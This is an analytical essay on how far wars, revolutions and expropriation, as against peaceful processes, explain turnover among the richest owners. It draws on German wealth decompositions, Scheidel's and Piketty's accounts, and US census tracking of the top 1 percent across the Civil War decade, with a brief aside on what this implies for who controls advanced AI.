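# Wars, revolutions and expropriation as causes of turnover among the richest owners

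## The claim and the distinctions needed to test it

In almost every society that kept records, a small group has owned much of the wealth, and its membership has changed over time. Scholars disagree about why. Some argue that most great fortunes were lost to war, revolution, confiscation or the collapse of a state. Others attribute most of the turnover to slower processes, as heirs divided estates, families spent their inheritances, and new trades made other people richer. The disagreement goes back at least to the Italian economist and sociologist Vilfredo Pareto, who called history "the graveyard of elites". According to Drochon's *What does ‘elites’ mean, and why do they always rule?* (2017), Pareto thought that a new ruling minority replaces an old one either by merging with it or by wiping it out in a revolution. He compared this to a river that flows smoothly most of the time and floods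 after a storm.

The question is how much of the turnover among the richest owners happens during wars, revolutions and expropriations. Recent interest in it owes much to the economist Thomas Piketty, whom Corey Payne credits with popularising the idea that war plays a role, and to the historian Walter Scheidel, author of *The Great Leveler*.

A violent shock is a war, revolution, conquest or state collapse that destroys or transfers property within a few years. Expropriation is the taking of property by a state or a new ruling group without full compensation, and it can happen without bloodshed. The strong form of the claim is that violent shocks, and the expropriations that came with them, caused more than half of all departures from the richest group over a few centuries. The weak form is only that shocks caused the largest and most sudden displacements, whatever their share of the total.

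The weak claim can hold even when the strong claim fails. Suppose we track the hundred richest families in a country, with a newcomer replacing each family that drops out. Thirty families drop out in each of nine peaceful decades, and eighty drop out in the tenth, when a revolution comes. The revolution is the largest single displacement, so the weak claim holds. But it accounts for only 80 of 350 departures, or 23 percent, and about thirty of those eighty families would probably have dropped out anyway. If only five families dropped out in each peaceful decade, the same revolution would account for 80 of 125 departures, or 64 percent, and the strong claim would hold as well. The strong claim therefore depends on how many families drop out in peaceful decades, and historians have written much less about those decades.

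A second difficulty is that readers often take Scheidel's book, which is about inequality, as a history of what happened to rich people. According to *Equal by Catastrophe*, an essay on the book, its lesson is that large estates and the wealthy classes that controlled them collapsed only in relatively rare times of chaos. That may be true, but figures on inequality cannot establish it, because inequality can fall while every rich family keeps its place among the richest.

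### Levelling, turnover and family persistence

In a hypothetical country of 100 people and 100 units of private wealth, the ten richest people hold 6 units each and the other ninety share the remaining 40. The top wealth share, the fraction of private wealth that the richest group holds, is 60 percent.

A war then halves the ten large fortunes and spares everyone else. The ten owners now hold 30 units out of 70, and the top wealth share has dropped to 43 percent. This is levelling: a fall in the top wealth share, whether or not the same people stay richest. In this case they do. Each of the ten still has 3 units, against an average of less than half a unit among the other ninety. (Had the war halved everybody's wealth, the top share would have stayed at 60 percent, and there would have been destruction without levelling.)

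If two of the ten richest owners in the starting distribution instead swap places with two outsiders, the newcomers have 6 units each and the two former owners have an ordinary holding. The top share is still 60 percent, so there is no levelling, but there is turnover, a change in who belongs to the richest group. The usual measure of turnover is the exit rate, the share of a top group's members who are no longer in it after a stated period, usually ten years. Here it is 20 percent. Conquest can produce this result on a large scale when an invader seizes the great estates and keeps them whole. It can even push the top share up. Law & Liberty's *The Rich You Will Always Have With You*, a review of Scheidel, notes that wars of plunder make inequality worse by giving elites new opportunities for extraction.

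A third quantity, family persistence, is the degree to which descendants of the rich are better off than others. Suppose the children of the two fallen owners end up with 2 units each. They are not among the richest ten, but they have twice the national average, so their families have lost their rank and kept much of their advantage. If the two newcomers were daughters of two of the remaining owners, a count of names would show two exits and two entries, even though no new family had joined the richest ten.

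Economists often measure family persistence with a rank-rank coefficient. In *Wealth Mobility in the United States*, Van Langenhove (2025) ranks parents and children from 1 to 100 within their own birth cohorts and fits a line to the two sets of ranks. The slope is the coefficient. A coefficient of 0 means that parents' rank does not predict children's rank. With a coefficient of 0.4, children whose parents are ten ranks apart are, on average, four ranks apart.

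The gap between levelling and turnover also has an exact form. Reading a rising top share as "the rich getting richer" assumes that the same households stay at the top, as Gomez points out in *Displacement and the Rise in Top Wealth Inequality* (2016). Gomez drops that assumption and derives, for a simple model in which each fortune grows at an average rate with random ups and downs, the yearly growth of a top group's share:

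growth of the top share = μ + ½(ζ − 1)ν²

The first term, μ, is the average growth of the fortunes already in the group, relative to the growth of all wealth in the economy. The second term is the contribution of displacement, where ν is the yearly spread of individual growth rates and ζ is the tail index, which is lower when wealth at the top is more concentrated. Displacement always adds to the share, because when an outsider overtakes a member, the group ends up with the larger of the two fortunes.

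With ζ = 1.5 and ν = 20 percent, displacement raises the top share by 1 percent a year. If the wealth of existing members grows 1 percent a year more slowly than the economy, the two effects cancel and the top share does not change. It could stay flat for a century while newcomers steadily replaced the people at the top. In the model, faster average growth in the wealth of the rich raises inequality and lengthens their stay in the top group. A wider spread of growth rates also raises inequality in the long run, but it shortens their stay.

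*Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares* (Gomez 2023), a later version of the work, gives deaths and population growth a separate term. This matters for the claim about violence because an owner who dies of natural causes and leaves everything to one child also drops off the list, and a careless count would treat that death the same as a bankruptcy.

Quite different kinds of models suggest that mobility cannot be inferred from inequality alone. *Inequality and Mobility in a Minimal Model for Evolving Income Distributions* (2025), which deals with incomes rather than wealth, finds that several assumptions about growth produce a similar rise in inequality but very different amounts of mobility. According to Van Langenhove, random investment returns, a wish to leave bequests, and lasting differences in earnings can each generate a realistic concentration of wealth, but they differ in who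 stays wealthy and for how long.

### How a fortune leaves the top

Division among heirs is the most mechanical of the peaceful ways a family can drop out of the richest group. If a family splits its fortune equally among three heirs every thirty years, the fortune has to outgrow average wealth by about 3.7 percent a year for each heir to be as rich, relative to the average, as the parent was. With two heirs the figure is about 2.3 percent. Marriage into equal wealth reduces the required growth, and primogeniture, which leaves the estate to the eldest son, avoids the division.

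Spending can ruin a whole class. Adam Smith gave the classic account in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). As AdamSmithWorks' *Guidebook to the Wealth of Nations* summarises it, merchants brought Europe's great barons "trinkets and baubles" from distant markets, the barons sold land to pay for them, and merchants bought the land. Giving wealth away also lowers the giver's rank. In *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth*, Arnott, Bernstein and Wu base part of their case against Piketty on spending and charity, arguing that family fortunes grow without limit only if the owners never dissipate them.

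Tax pushes fewer families out of the ranks of the richest in practice than on paper, at least in the United States. *Taxing Dynasties* estimates that 80 to 90 percent of the wealth American families have set aside for heirs will probably never face the estate tax under current law, mostly because of trusts. Heirs can also lose fortunes through bad investment, which is easy to mistake for extravagance. *How Do Inheritances Shape Wealth Inequality?*, a study of Swedish records, attributes the difference between heirs who ran down their inheritances and heirs who kept them to the returns they earned, not to how much they consumed.

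Owners can also drop off a rich list through overtaking, without losing any wealth. If an owner has twice the wealth needed to enter the list, and that fortune grows by 3 percent a year while the entry threshold grows by 6 percent, the owner will drop off after about twenty-four years despite getting richer every year.

Violent exits differ in what the owner loses. Destruction removes the asset, though the owner of a bombed factory usually keeps the site. Confiscation leaves the asset intact but changes its owner. Hyperinflation wipes out people who hold cash, bonds and mortgages, and relieves their debtors. It counts here because it often follows a lost war or the breakdown of a state's finances. Death and exile remove the person, though an exile with money abroad may remain rich when an exiled landowner would not. When a state collapses, owners lose rents and salaries without any seizure,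 because no government is left to enforce or pay them. A 2017 New Statesman article on Scheidel's book mentions Roman aristocrats who depended on handouts from the pope after the state collapsed.

Some cases belong on both lists. A parliament at war may vote a capital levy, a one-off tax on wealth. The levy is a statute, perhaps one that rich members voted for, but it might never have passed without the war. Hoyer (2018), in *Pulling a Little Optimism Out of a Very Grim Account*, argues against Scheidel that war gets most of the attention in such cases when reforms were at least as responsible. Japan's distribution of wealth and income became far more equal after the Second World War, but the American occupation had also brought in progressive taxes and protections for labour. In Scandinavia, reformers had advocated redistributive taxes and welfare spending for years before the war helped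 turn them into law.

The strong claim depends heavily on how taxes that a war made possible are classified. If they all count as violence, much of the turnover in the twentieth century supports the claim, but violence may not account for most turnover if these taxes are treated as ordinary legislation. It is sensible to keep such cases separate and check whether the verdict depends on them.

### Selection, and why it matters for AI

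Selection means lasting differences in traits, such as saving, investing or competing, that make some owners' holdings outgrow those of others with similar wealth. Van Langenhove distinguishes type dependence, where two people at the same wealth rank save or invest differently because of preferences, culture or social norms, from scale dependence, where behaviour changes with wealth itself, for instance because richer people can access better funds. Selection works on type dependence. Scale dependence widens the gaps between ranks without changing the order of owners. A family that invests well only because it is rich would have no special advantage after losing everything.

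Selection is fairly weak over a few decades. Suppose two owners start with equal wealth, but one's fortune grows faster by an average of 2 percentage points a year. Without luck, that owner would be about 2.7 times as rich as the other after fifty years. If each fortune also fluctuates independently by 20 percent a year, the better grower has only about a 69 percent chance of being ahead by then. A confiscation of nine-tenths of the better grower's wealth would cancel well over a century of the growth advantage. Peaceful turnover doesn't prove selection, because ordinary luck can produce plenty of it. Refuting the strong claim about violence would therefore not show that the best growers win.

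Shocks can be random or targeted. A random shock hits owners regardless of any trait that matters for growth in ordinary times; destruction in an earthquake zone or along a front line may come close to this. A targeted shock affects owners differently according to some trait, such as the kind of asset they hold or their political allegiance. Hyperinflation, for example, ruins cautious bondholders but spares industrialists with debts, and a new regime may spare its allies. The trait that protects an owner may have nothing to do with growth, and where conspicuous success attracts confiscation, the owners best at growing their fortunes may be the first to lose them.

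This bears on who would end up controlling advanced AI. An owner of AI is a person, company or state with the legal or practical power to direct advanced AI systems and the computers they run on. If a few such owners come to control much of the world's productive capacity, control might drift towards those who save most, reinvest most and compete hardest, because their holdings compound fastest. This selection would need enough time to work. If wars, coups and seizures decide who lasts, the survivors' traits may be weak evidence of who was best at growing, because they may have survived by being on the winning side or out of reach. History can show how often shocks overrode selection among landlords, bankers and industrialists, though whether AI would change the odds is a separate question.

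### Which evidence measures what

No single body of evidence covers all three quantities.

| Kind of evidence | Levelling | Turnover | Family persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| National wealth shares | Yes | No | No |
| Records that follow rich individuals | Only with figures for total wealth | Yes | Only if linked to relatives |
| Studies of families after expropriation or defeat | No | In part, through the first fall | Yes |
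| Histories of replaced ruling classes | Rarely | Yes, though often in land and offices | Sometimes |
| Records of companies, stock markets and states | No | Yes, among companies and states | No |
| Cases of government action against technology owners | No | Yes, one owner at a time | No |

Rich lists allow the most direct count of turnover. In *Wealth rheology*, Burda, Krawczyk and colleagues (2021) compare successive lists using the overlap ratio, which is the fraction of names the lists share, and rank correlations, which measure reshuffling among the people who stay on the list. If two lists of equal length are ten years apart, the exit rate over that decade is one minus the overlap ratio. But rich lists are a modern invention, and few span a revolution.

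Household surveys follow ordinary families for decades but tend to miss the very rich. Van Langenhove's source, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, misses a small number of ultra-wealthy American households. This barely affects a ranking of the whole population, but it would make a study of the hundred largest fortunes unreliable.

Company records cover long periods and are fairly complete, but a company's failure is a separate event from its owner losing a fortune. A company can fail after its founder has sold out at the peak, or survive for a century while its shares pass through many hands.

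## National wealth shares before and after the great shocks

In six Western countries with long records, the richest 1 percent owned 50 to 70 percent of private wealth around 1910 and 20 to 30 percent in the 1970s, according to Waldenström's *Wealth and History* (2021). Two world wars, the Great Depression and several communist revolutions happened in between. Much of the case that violence brought down the rich rests on this fall in the top share. Few economists dispute its rough size, but they disagree about how much of it the wars caused.

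### Scheidel's four forces

In *The Great Leveler* (2017), Scheidel argues that only four forces have ever reduced inequality on a large scale: mass-mobilisation war, transformative revolution, state failure and lethal pandemics. Governments that conscript whole populations need money and consent, so they tax the rich heavily, control profits and rents, and make promises to workers and soldiers. Revolutionaries seize property, and when a state collapses, its elite lose their rents and salaries. A pandemic kills workers but leaves land and buildings intact, which pushes wages up and rents down, as happened after the Black Death in the fourteenth century.

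A pandemic is not a violent shock in the sense used here, because it leaves property intact and transfers it only through inheritance. The fall in inequality after the Black Death supports Scheidel's thesis, but it is not evidence that wars and revolutions displaced the rich.

His best-documented case is the Second World War, which he summarised in *Inequality*, a 2019 VoxEU column. In a dozen countries that took part, the income share of the top 1 percent fell by nearly a third on average. The drop was 6 percent in New Zealand, a quarter in the United States, a third in Britain, half in France and two-thirds in Japan. The decline was also fast. In France, 92 percent of the net fall between 1938 and the early 1980s had happened by 1945.

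Physical destruction was part of the cause. France lost two-thirds of its capital stock, and Japan lost a quarter of its housing and 80 percent of its merchant ships. Taxes were much of the rest. Across twenty countries, the average top income tax rate reached almost two-thirds in the early 1940s, and the average top estate tax rate reached a third. In Poland, where communist rule followed the war, the income share of the top 1 percent more than halved between 1935 and 1947 and halved again by 1955.

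Most of these figures describe income, which is an imperfect guide to ownership. A shareholder whose government caps dividends during a war receives less money that year but owns as many shares as before. There is less evidence on wealth, but it also suggests a decline. In seven countries that the wars affected, the top 1 percent's share of wealth fell by about a third on average between 1914 and 1945, a period that also includes the Depression.

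Critics have concentrated on how Scheidel chose his cases. Hoyer finds the individual histories convincing but objects that the book relies on accumulating examples of shocks followed by levelling. A proper test would also examine whether societies without shocks stayed unequal and whether shocks reliably led to levelling. Several Latin American countries became more equal for a time in the 1950s and 1960s without a recent catastrophe, and Scheidel discusses them only briefly. Roberto Iacono, in a review for the London School of Economics, adds two cases from before the world wars. Inequality fell in Finland between 1850 and 1900 as growth reached more of the population, and in Norway between 1892 and 1914. These cases refute the view that only violence reduces inequality, but they are weaker evidence against Scheidel's more careful claim that peaceful levelling has always been smaller.

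### Piketty's account of 1914 to 1945

For the twentieth century, Scheidel draws on Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014), which describes a more specific mechanism. Piketty compares r, the average yearly return on capital, with g, the economy's growth rate. If r is 5 percent and g is 1 percent, a fortune grows faster than the economy if its owner reinvests more than a fifth of the return. Before 1914, low taxes and light regulation let Europe's large fortunes compound this way for decades. War, inflation and the Depression then cut returns, and during the Second World War the overall return on capital fell below the growth rate. High taxes on income and inheritance kept the old fortunes from recovering until governments reversed these policies in the 1980s.

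Brassac (2026) lists the shocks that fell disproportionately on the rich in France around the Second World War: higher income taxes, capped dividends, the loss of foreign assets, nationalisations, rent controls, and a requisition of foreign securities in 1946 and 1947. Inflation affected a much wider group. Some of these measures, such as uncompensated seizure, are expropriation by any definition, while others, such as rent control, are ordinary regulation under which owners could keep their property.

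Piketty has always given politics a large role in explaining the distribution of wealth. According to *Toward a political history of capital*, an essay on his book, he regards progressive taxes as essentially a product of the world wars, without which governments could not have overcome resistance to them. His retrospective, *Capital in the 21st Century, Ten Years Later* (2025), places the wars within a longer movement towards equality that began in the late eighteenth century. He argues that revolts, strikes and wars weaken the defenders of existing institutions, but that the outcome depends on which new institutions people can agree on. Russia, where the Bolsheviks abolished private property, later became what Piketty calls the world capital of the oligarchs.

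Piketty also suggests that extreme inequality before 1914 helped cause the two world wars. If so, concentrated wealth contributed to the events that dispersed it, and the wars were not outside accidents that interrupted its accumulation. He offers this as one interpretation and does not test it in the retrospective. Testing it would be hard because there have been only two wars on that scale.

### What moved the German share

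Germany went through almost every kind of shock on Scheidel's list within forty years, and it kept good tax records for much of that time. The most thorough study of a single country, *Wealth and its Distribution in Germany, 1895–2021* (Albers, Bartels and Schularick 2026), combines tax and archival data with household surveys and rich lists. In its estimates, the top 1 percent's share of wealth fell from close to 50 percent in 1895 to 26 percent today, and nearly all of the fall came between 1914 and 1952.

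They then try to attribute the fall to particular events. Calculating the top share takes three inputs: the number of households, total private wealth, and the wealth of the households rich enough to pay wealth tax. To estimate the effect of an event, they change only the inputs it affected and recalculate the share. For the territory Germany lost after the First World War, for example, they remove the lost provinces from the 1913 wealth figures and compare the resulting share with the actual share in 1913. The difference is 0.3 percentage points.

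Changes in asset prices affect some rich people more than others. To account for this, the economists divide wealthy households into five types: rural landowners, urban landowners, owners of listed companies, owners of unlisted companies, and rentiers living off financial assets. They assume that each type held mostly its typical asset and apply the recorded price changes to those holdings.

The table groups the estimates from the working-paper version, *Wealth and its Distribution in Germany, 1895-2018* (2022), by type of cause. The figures are percentage-point changes in the top 1 percent's wealth share.

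| Cause | 1913–1927 | 1927–1934 | 1934–1952 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War deaths, border changes and refugees | −0.7 | – | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Persecution of German Jews | – | – | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Bombing and seizure of factories | – | – | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Asset prices, inflation and currency reform | −2.4 | −4.9 | +0.2 | −7.1 |
| Bankruptcies | – | −2.2 | – | −2.2 |
| Wartime and post-war taxes on capital | – | – | −4.0 | −4.0 |
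| Unexplained | −1.3 | −0.3 | −2.9 | −4.5 |
| Observed change | −4.4 | −7.4 | −10.7 | −22.5 |

Falling asset prices did more than anything else to reduce the richest households' share of wealth in Germany. Between 1913 and 1927 business and financial equity lost 57 percent of its value. The First World War had destroyed almost no physical capital in the country, but investors would pay much less for a share of business profits. During the Depression share prices halved again, while house prices fell by a fifth and farm values by a tenth. Since the richest households owned most of the businesses, they lost the most.

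The Depression, which was not a violent shock, accounts for a third of the fall. The other two-thirds, or 15.1 points, came in the two periods that contain the wars and their aftermath. Whether all of that can be attributed to violence depends largely on how one classifies the Lastenausgleich, or equalisation of burdens, which the West German parliament passed in 1952. This law took half the net wealth that households and companies had owned in 1948, apart from a small allowance, to compensate refugees and people whose property the war had destroyed. Albers and colleagues estimate that this levy and some smaller ones just after the war lowered the top share by 3 points.

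The war periods account for 67 percent of the fall in Germany's top wealth share if the levy counts as violence, and 54 percent if it counts as legislation. In the second case, about 4 of the remaining 12 percentage points have no identified cause. Violence explains a large part of the fall either way, but its share is well above half only if the levy is included.

These estimates are less precise than their decimal places imply. There are no wealth-tax statistics for the years between 1934 and 1953, so the largest fall is measured from just two observations many years apart. The method also ignores indirect effects. The capital levy probably reduced investment for years, because the country was short of capital, but the 3 points include only its immediate effect.

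In *The Great Leveler According to HANK*, Luetticke, Meyer and colleagues (2025) use a macroeconomic model in which households differ in wealth, and compare its predictions with data on inequality in German towns during the Second World War. In the model, destruction lowers top incomes by depressing profits, while taxation changes the distribution of wealth the most. Inflation has little effect on top shares, though it helps poorer households by shrinking their debts.

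### Growth from below

Waldenström thinks the debate has paid too much attention to what the rich lost. The top share can also fall because other people's wealth grows. Suppose the richest 1 percent own 60 units of wealth out of 100. If their fortunes stay the same while everyone else's wealth rises from 40 units to 240, the top share drops from 60 percent to 20 percent.

Waldenström finds that top wealth shares were lower in 1980 than in 1910 because the bottom 90 percent had become richer, while the top 1 percent had not become poorer. Around 1900, most private wealth consisted of farmland and businesses, which belonged mainly to the rich. Housing and pension savings, much of which ordinary households own, grew from about a quarter of private wealth in 1950 to about three-quarters today. In *Position Paper on Wealth inequality and inheritance taxation* (2025), Waldenström reports that home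 ownership rose from 20 or 30 percent of households in 1900 to between 50 and 70 percent in many countries by the end of the century. He attributes this rise to democracy, schooling, higher wages and easier mortgages.

His other main argument is that Europe had less wealth before 1914 than the standard series shows, which would mean the wars destroyed less of it. That series, which Piketty built with the economist Gabriel Zucman, puts private wealth at 600 to 800 percent of national income in the nineteenth century and shows it collapsing during the wars. Later researchers have revised the figure just before the First World War from 600 to 500 percent for Germany and from 700 to 450 percent for Britain. The British revision comes from the economist Jakob Madsen, who found that the old series included the wealth of southern Ireland but left out its income, counted some government securities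 twice, and treated part of farmers' earnings as profit from capital. The old series also switched to a new source in 1920, which may explain much of its enormous drop between 1913 and 1920.

The revision weakens Piketty's account of Britain more than his account of the world. In *Global Wealth Accumulation and Ownership Patterns, 1800-2025* (2025), Bauluz, Brassac and colleagues, including Piketty, used the newer series for Germany, Spain and Sweden and still found that the world's capital fell from about 500 percent of a year's output in 1910 to 300 percent in 1950. But the ratio of wealth to income does not measure how wealth was distributed.

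Waldenström's comparison of 1910 with 1980 leaves out the years between, so a fortune that fell by two-thirds between 1914 and 1950 and then tripled would appear unchanged. The comparison shows that the wars did not make the rich as a group permanently poorer. It cannot show that they lost nothing in the meantime, or that the rich of 1980 were descended from the rich of 1910.

The timing in Germany also fits Waldenström's explanation badly. West German home ownership rose from 27 percent in 1950 to almost 40 percent in the 1980s, and housing wealth doubled relative to national income. If wealth growth below the top had driven the levelling, the top 1 percent's share should have kept falling during those decades, but nearly all of its decline was over by 1952, and it then stayed around 24 percent. Waldenström acknowledges that Germany and France may be exceptions. His explanation works better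 for countries where the decline was slow and continued into the 1970s.

### Countries that stayed out of the wars

Much of the argument depends on the neutral countries. Waldenström points out that top wealth shares in Sweden and Spain, which suffered no battlefield destruction in the world wars, followed much the same path as those in France, Germany and Britain. If so, battlefield destruction probably mattered less than people thought.

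Spain is a poor example because it fought a devastating civil war from 1936 to 1939. Its wealth series also has a gap between 1958 and 1984, which makes the decline hard to date.

Sweden's neutrality in both world wars poses a challenge to the war explanation, but its defenders argue that the wars affected neutral countries too. These countries traded with the belligerents, feared invasion and paid for large armies, and their voters watched other governments tax the rich. Scheidel reports that top income shares also fell in Ireland, Portugal, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland during the Second World War. He describes the Swedish Social Democrats' budget proposals of 1947 and 1948 as a product of the war years. Albers and colleagues make a similar argument about wealth. They suggest that Germany, despite its upheavals, followed much the same path as its neighbours because the shocks were shared.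 The Depression lowered the value of businesses everywhere, and governments responded to the wars in similar ways. Piketty thinks revolution abroad also played a part. He doubts that Western property owners would have accepted social security and progressive income taxes without pressure from the Soviet Union.

Some of this is persuasive, but it makes the claim very hard to refute. If war can reduce inequality in a country that does not fight, through the example it sets or the fears it arouses, then hardly any country in the mid-twentieth century could count as evidence against the claim. Some details also favour Waldenström. By Scheidel's own account, Sweden is the only country with data where income levelling was not much faster during the war than afterwards. Iacono notes that historians trace the growth of Scandinavian trade unions largely to domestic developments in working life. Scheidel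 also concedes that the reasons for Portugal's dramatic wartime levelling "remain to be explained".

Latin America comes closer to a real test because it was further from the fighting. Inequality there generally rose between 1938 and 1970, as Scheidel would predict. In Argentina it rose during the Second World War, as landowners and other exporters profited from selling food and raw materials. However, Latin America also differed from Europe in its schools, labour laws and distribution of land, so Waldenström could predict the same rise from those differences.

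The indirect effects of war matter less for explaining who lost their place among the richest than for explaining inequality. A Swedish industrialist who paid higher taxes to an elected government after a war Sweden did not fight in is a weak example of an owner brought down by violence.

### Wars before industrialisation

The twentieth century may also be a misleading guide to how wars usually affect inequality. Alfani's *Inequality in history* covers about seven centuries, the period for which a few countries have roughly comparable estimates, many of the early ones derived from property-tax registers. In Alfani's work on Italy, the richest tenth's share of wealth fell sharply after the Black Death and then rose for more than three hundred years, even though armies fought across the peninsula for much of that time. This suggests that wars do not generally make societies more equal.

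The plague of 1630 killed around a third of the people of northern Italy but caused no levelling of wealth comparable to that which followed the Black Death in the fourteenth century. Alfani attributes the difference to a change in how rich families passed on property. When the Black Death struck, large estates were divided among several heirs, some of whom sold their portions. By the seventeenth century, many families had placed their estates under entails, legal arrangements that kept the property whole and prevented heirs from selling it.

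The most direct study of war in this period is Felix Schaff's *Warfare and Economic Inequality* (2023), which matches estimates of inequality in 75 German localities with more than 700 conflicts between 1400 and 1800. Schaff finds that ordinary wars made towns more unequal, because towns raised much of the money to fight through taxes that fell more heavily on poorer residents. The Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648 was an exception. It reduced inequality because its destruction outweighed the effect of the taxes.

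War seems to have affected wealth shares differently in a town in 1500 than in a state in 1945 mostly because different people paid for it. Twentieth-century governments had income-tax offices and millions of conscripts who could vote, and they made the rich pay a large part of the cost. In towns where the rich controlled the council that set the taxes, war could leave them further ahead of their neighbours.

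### What a falling share leaves open

The families in the top 1 percent in 1913 cannot have owned a larger share of wealth in 1952 than that year's top 1 percent, who were by definition the richest households. Leaving aside changes in borders and in the number of households, the 1913 families' combined share must therefore have fallen by at least as much as the top share did. This is compatible with any amount of turnover among them.

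Germany's 1952 levy lowered the top wealth share more than any other measure during the war and its aftermath, yet it probably displaced few of the richest owners. A flat levy of one half reduces fortunes of 200 and 100 to 100 and 50, leaving their order unchanged. Owners could also pay in quarterly instalments until 1979. These came to only 4 to 6 percent of the original charge each year, which many could pay out of profits without selling their firms.

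The price changes after the First World War lowered the top share by less, but they must have changed the ranking among the rich far more. Farmland rose in value by about 15 percent between 1913 and 1927, while business equity lost 57 percent. A landowner who started with 100 units would have ended with 115, overtaking an industrialist who started with 200 and ended with 86, even if both had saved and managed equally well.

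Even the most extreme expropriation can barely change a national wealth share, as the persecution of German Jews shows. In 1934 Jewish households made up 0.8 percent of households in the territory that later became West Germany and owned 3.1 percent of private wealth. The Nazi state and private looters robbed them through special taxes, forced transfers and theft, and the regime murdered many of them. Albers and colleagues estimate that all this lowered the top 1 percent's share by one percentage point. Much of the property went to other private households, and where a rich buyer took over a rich victim's firm, the share would hardly have changed.

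The series also loses track of owners in the east. An estate owner who fled west with nothing appears in the later figures only as one more poor household. About a third of Germany's private wealth lay in territory that did not become part of West Germany, but leaving that territory out changes the top share by only 0.02 percentage points, because it contained both rich industrial and poor farming regions. The refugees increased the number of households, which enlarged the top 1 percent and raised its share by 0.8 points. Soldiers' deaths in the First World War had the opposite effect. Some 860,000 fewer households formed, so the top 1 percent contained fewer households and its share fell by half a point, although no rich owner had lost any money.

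Some German families stayed rich through both wars, but the national series could not have shown this. Nor could Scheidel's most striking figures on individual fortunes, which are based on estates. The value of the largest 0.01 percent of estates in France fell by two-thirds during the Second World War, and the value of the largest 1 percent in Japan fell by nine-tenths. Estates are left by people who have died, so these figures compare the fortunes of different people.

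## Rich individuals followed through peace and war

Only records that name the same person at least twice can show whether particular rich people kept their places, and such records are scarce for periods that include a war. The United States is an exception because census takers asked people about their property just before and just after the Civil War of 1861 to 1865. *The Gilded Age and Beyond* (Kalsi and Ward, 2025) uses the census returns to follow the richest 1 percent through the war decade, the peaceful decade before it and the Great Depression. The sources for more recent times are the yearly *Forbes* list of the richest Americans and Norway's tax records, both of which cover long periods of peace.

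### Matching Americans from one census to the next

Kalsi and Ward used the complete censuses of 1850 to 1940 and the Census Tree, a set of links between census entries that appear to describe the same person because the name, birth year and birthplace agree. Some links come from family trees on the genealogy website FamilySearch. The links let Kalsi and Ward follow about 85 million people over ten-year spans. They had property values at the start and end of the span for about 35 million, and roughly 357,000 of those observations began in the top 1 percent.

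No census asked about total wealth, so Kalsi and Ward used the property values that were recorded. The 1850 census recorded the value of real estate. The 1860 and 1870 censuses also covered personal property, which meant cash, shares, bonds, livestock and, in 1860, enslaved people. Census takers didn't ask about property again until 1930 and 1940, when they recorded the value of owners' homes. Kalsi and Ward ranked people against others of about the same age, so a 30-year-old needed less property than a 50-year-old to reach the top 1 percent.

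Researchers counted live-in servants to cover part of the gap between 1870 and 1930. Many middle-class families had one servant, but fewer than 1 percent of households had two or more. Census takers were also less likely to get the number of servants wrong than the value of an estate. Among the 400 largest taxpayers of 1923 and 1924 whom researchers could find in the 1920 census, 80 percent had several live-in servants. John D. Rockefeller Jr., the oil heir, had nineteen. But the measure misses most of the rich, since only 15 percent of households in the top 1 percent by home value in 1930 had more than one live-in servant.

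### The Civil War decade

In the peaceful 1850s, 71.4 percent of the people in the top 1 percent dropped out of it within ten years. The Civil War ended slavery and devastated the South, yet it raised the national exit rate for that decade by only six percentage points, to 77.4 percent. The rate was 72.3 percent in the 1930s. Among households with two or more servants, between 65 and 76 percent no longer had them ten years later, depending on the decade.

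The share of the richest who dropped out of that group varied widely by region. In the 1850s it was only 31 percent in Alabama, compared with 84 percent in New York and 86 percent in Maine. In the 1860s it was between 85 and 98 percent across the South, around 50 percent in Indiana, Ohio and Michigan, and 39 percent in Connecticut.

The national rate hardly moved because the top 1 percent has a fixed number of places. Suppose there are 100 places, half of them held by southerners, and 35 people from each region drop out in an ordinary decade. A war then ruins 45 of the 50 southerners, which frees ten more places than usual. If ten northerners who would otherwise have dropped out keep their places, only 25 northerners leave, and the national total is still 70. If newcomers take all ten places instead, the total rises to 80. The small national rise and the low northern exit rates suggest that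 newcomers took some of the extra places and that other places went to northerners who stayed in the top 1 percent without unusual gains in their own wealth.

Part of the regional reversal probably comes from a change in the census questions. The 1850 ranking counts only real estate, while the 1860 ranking also counts the people whom slaveholders held as property. This would have raised southern planters in the 1860 ranking and lowered northerners whose wealth was mostly land and buildings. As a result, the South would look more stable in the 1850s than it was, and the North less stable. The change does not affect the southern collapse of the 1860s, because census takers asked about both kinds of property in 1860 and 1870. Emancipation, without compensation to Confederate slaveholders, abolished much of the property they had reported in 1860.

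Even then, earlier wealth still counted for something. In South Carolina, people who had been in the top 1 percent in 1860 had 13 times the odds of being there in 1870 that other people had. (Many slaveholders' descendants also recovered later.)

In the 1930s, exit rates in some states were as high as in most of the defeated South, but without any violence. In Montana 87 percent of the top 1 percent dropped out, and in South Dakota 95 percent did. Kalsi and Ward point out that the Depression was especially severe in that part of the country. These figures cover fairly few people and compare home values rather than whole fortunes. But they suggest that when a region's property loses value relative to the rest of the country, its richest people can lose their national rank, whether the cause is war or an economic slump.

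An exit rate also doesn't measure how far people fell. A planter who lost everything and a merchant who slipped from the 99th percentile to the 98th each count as one exit. The South probably had many more exits like the planter's in the war decade.

### How much of the turnover is error

An exit rate above 70 percent in a peaceful decade is surprisingly high, and bad data could produce it. If the records of two different men called John Smith are linked by mistake and the first man was rich, the second almost certainly was not, because 99 percent of people are outside the top 1 percent. The false link then looks like a lost fortune. A misread number can have the same effect. In one case a transcriber turned real estate worth $3,000.00 into $300,000, which would put a modest owner among the rich for one census only.

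Kalsi and Ward recalculated the exit rate in several ways to see how much such errors mattered.

| Method | Share leaving within ten years (%) |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, all three decades | 72.0 |
| Real estate and home values only | 71.4 |
| At least two members of the household linked | 68.8 |
| Only values that two transcriptions agree on | 71.2 |
| Average property of the six nearest neighbours | 77.4 |
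| Two or more live-in servants, 1900–1940 | 71 |

The check on linked households is the most useful against false matches, because a computer is unlikely to mismatch both a husband and his wife. It lowers the exit rate by only about three points. To reduce errors in reported wealth, Kalsi and Ward also averaged each person's 1850 and 1860 figures before ranking them, which lowered the exit rate for the 1860s from 77.4 to 73.2 percent.

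Doctors and lawyers provide another estimate of how many links could be false. Between 20 and 25 percent of people who gave one of these occupations did not give it again ten years later. Some had retired or changed careers, but all of them can be counted as false links to get a high estimate. If the same share of links for rich people were false, and nearly all of those false links looked like exits, the true exit rate would be about 64 percent instead of 72.

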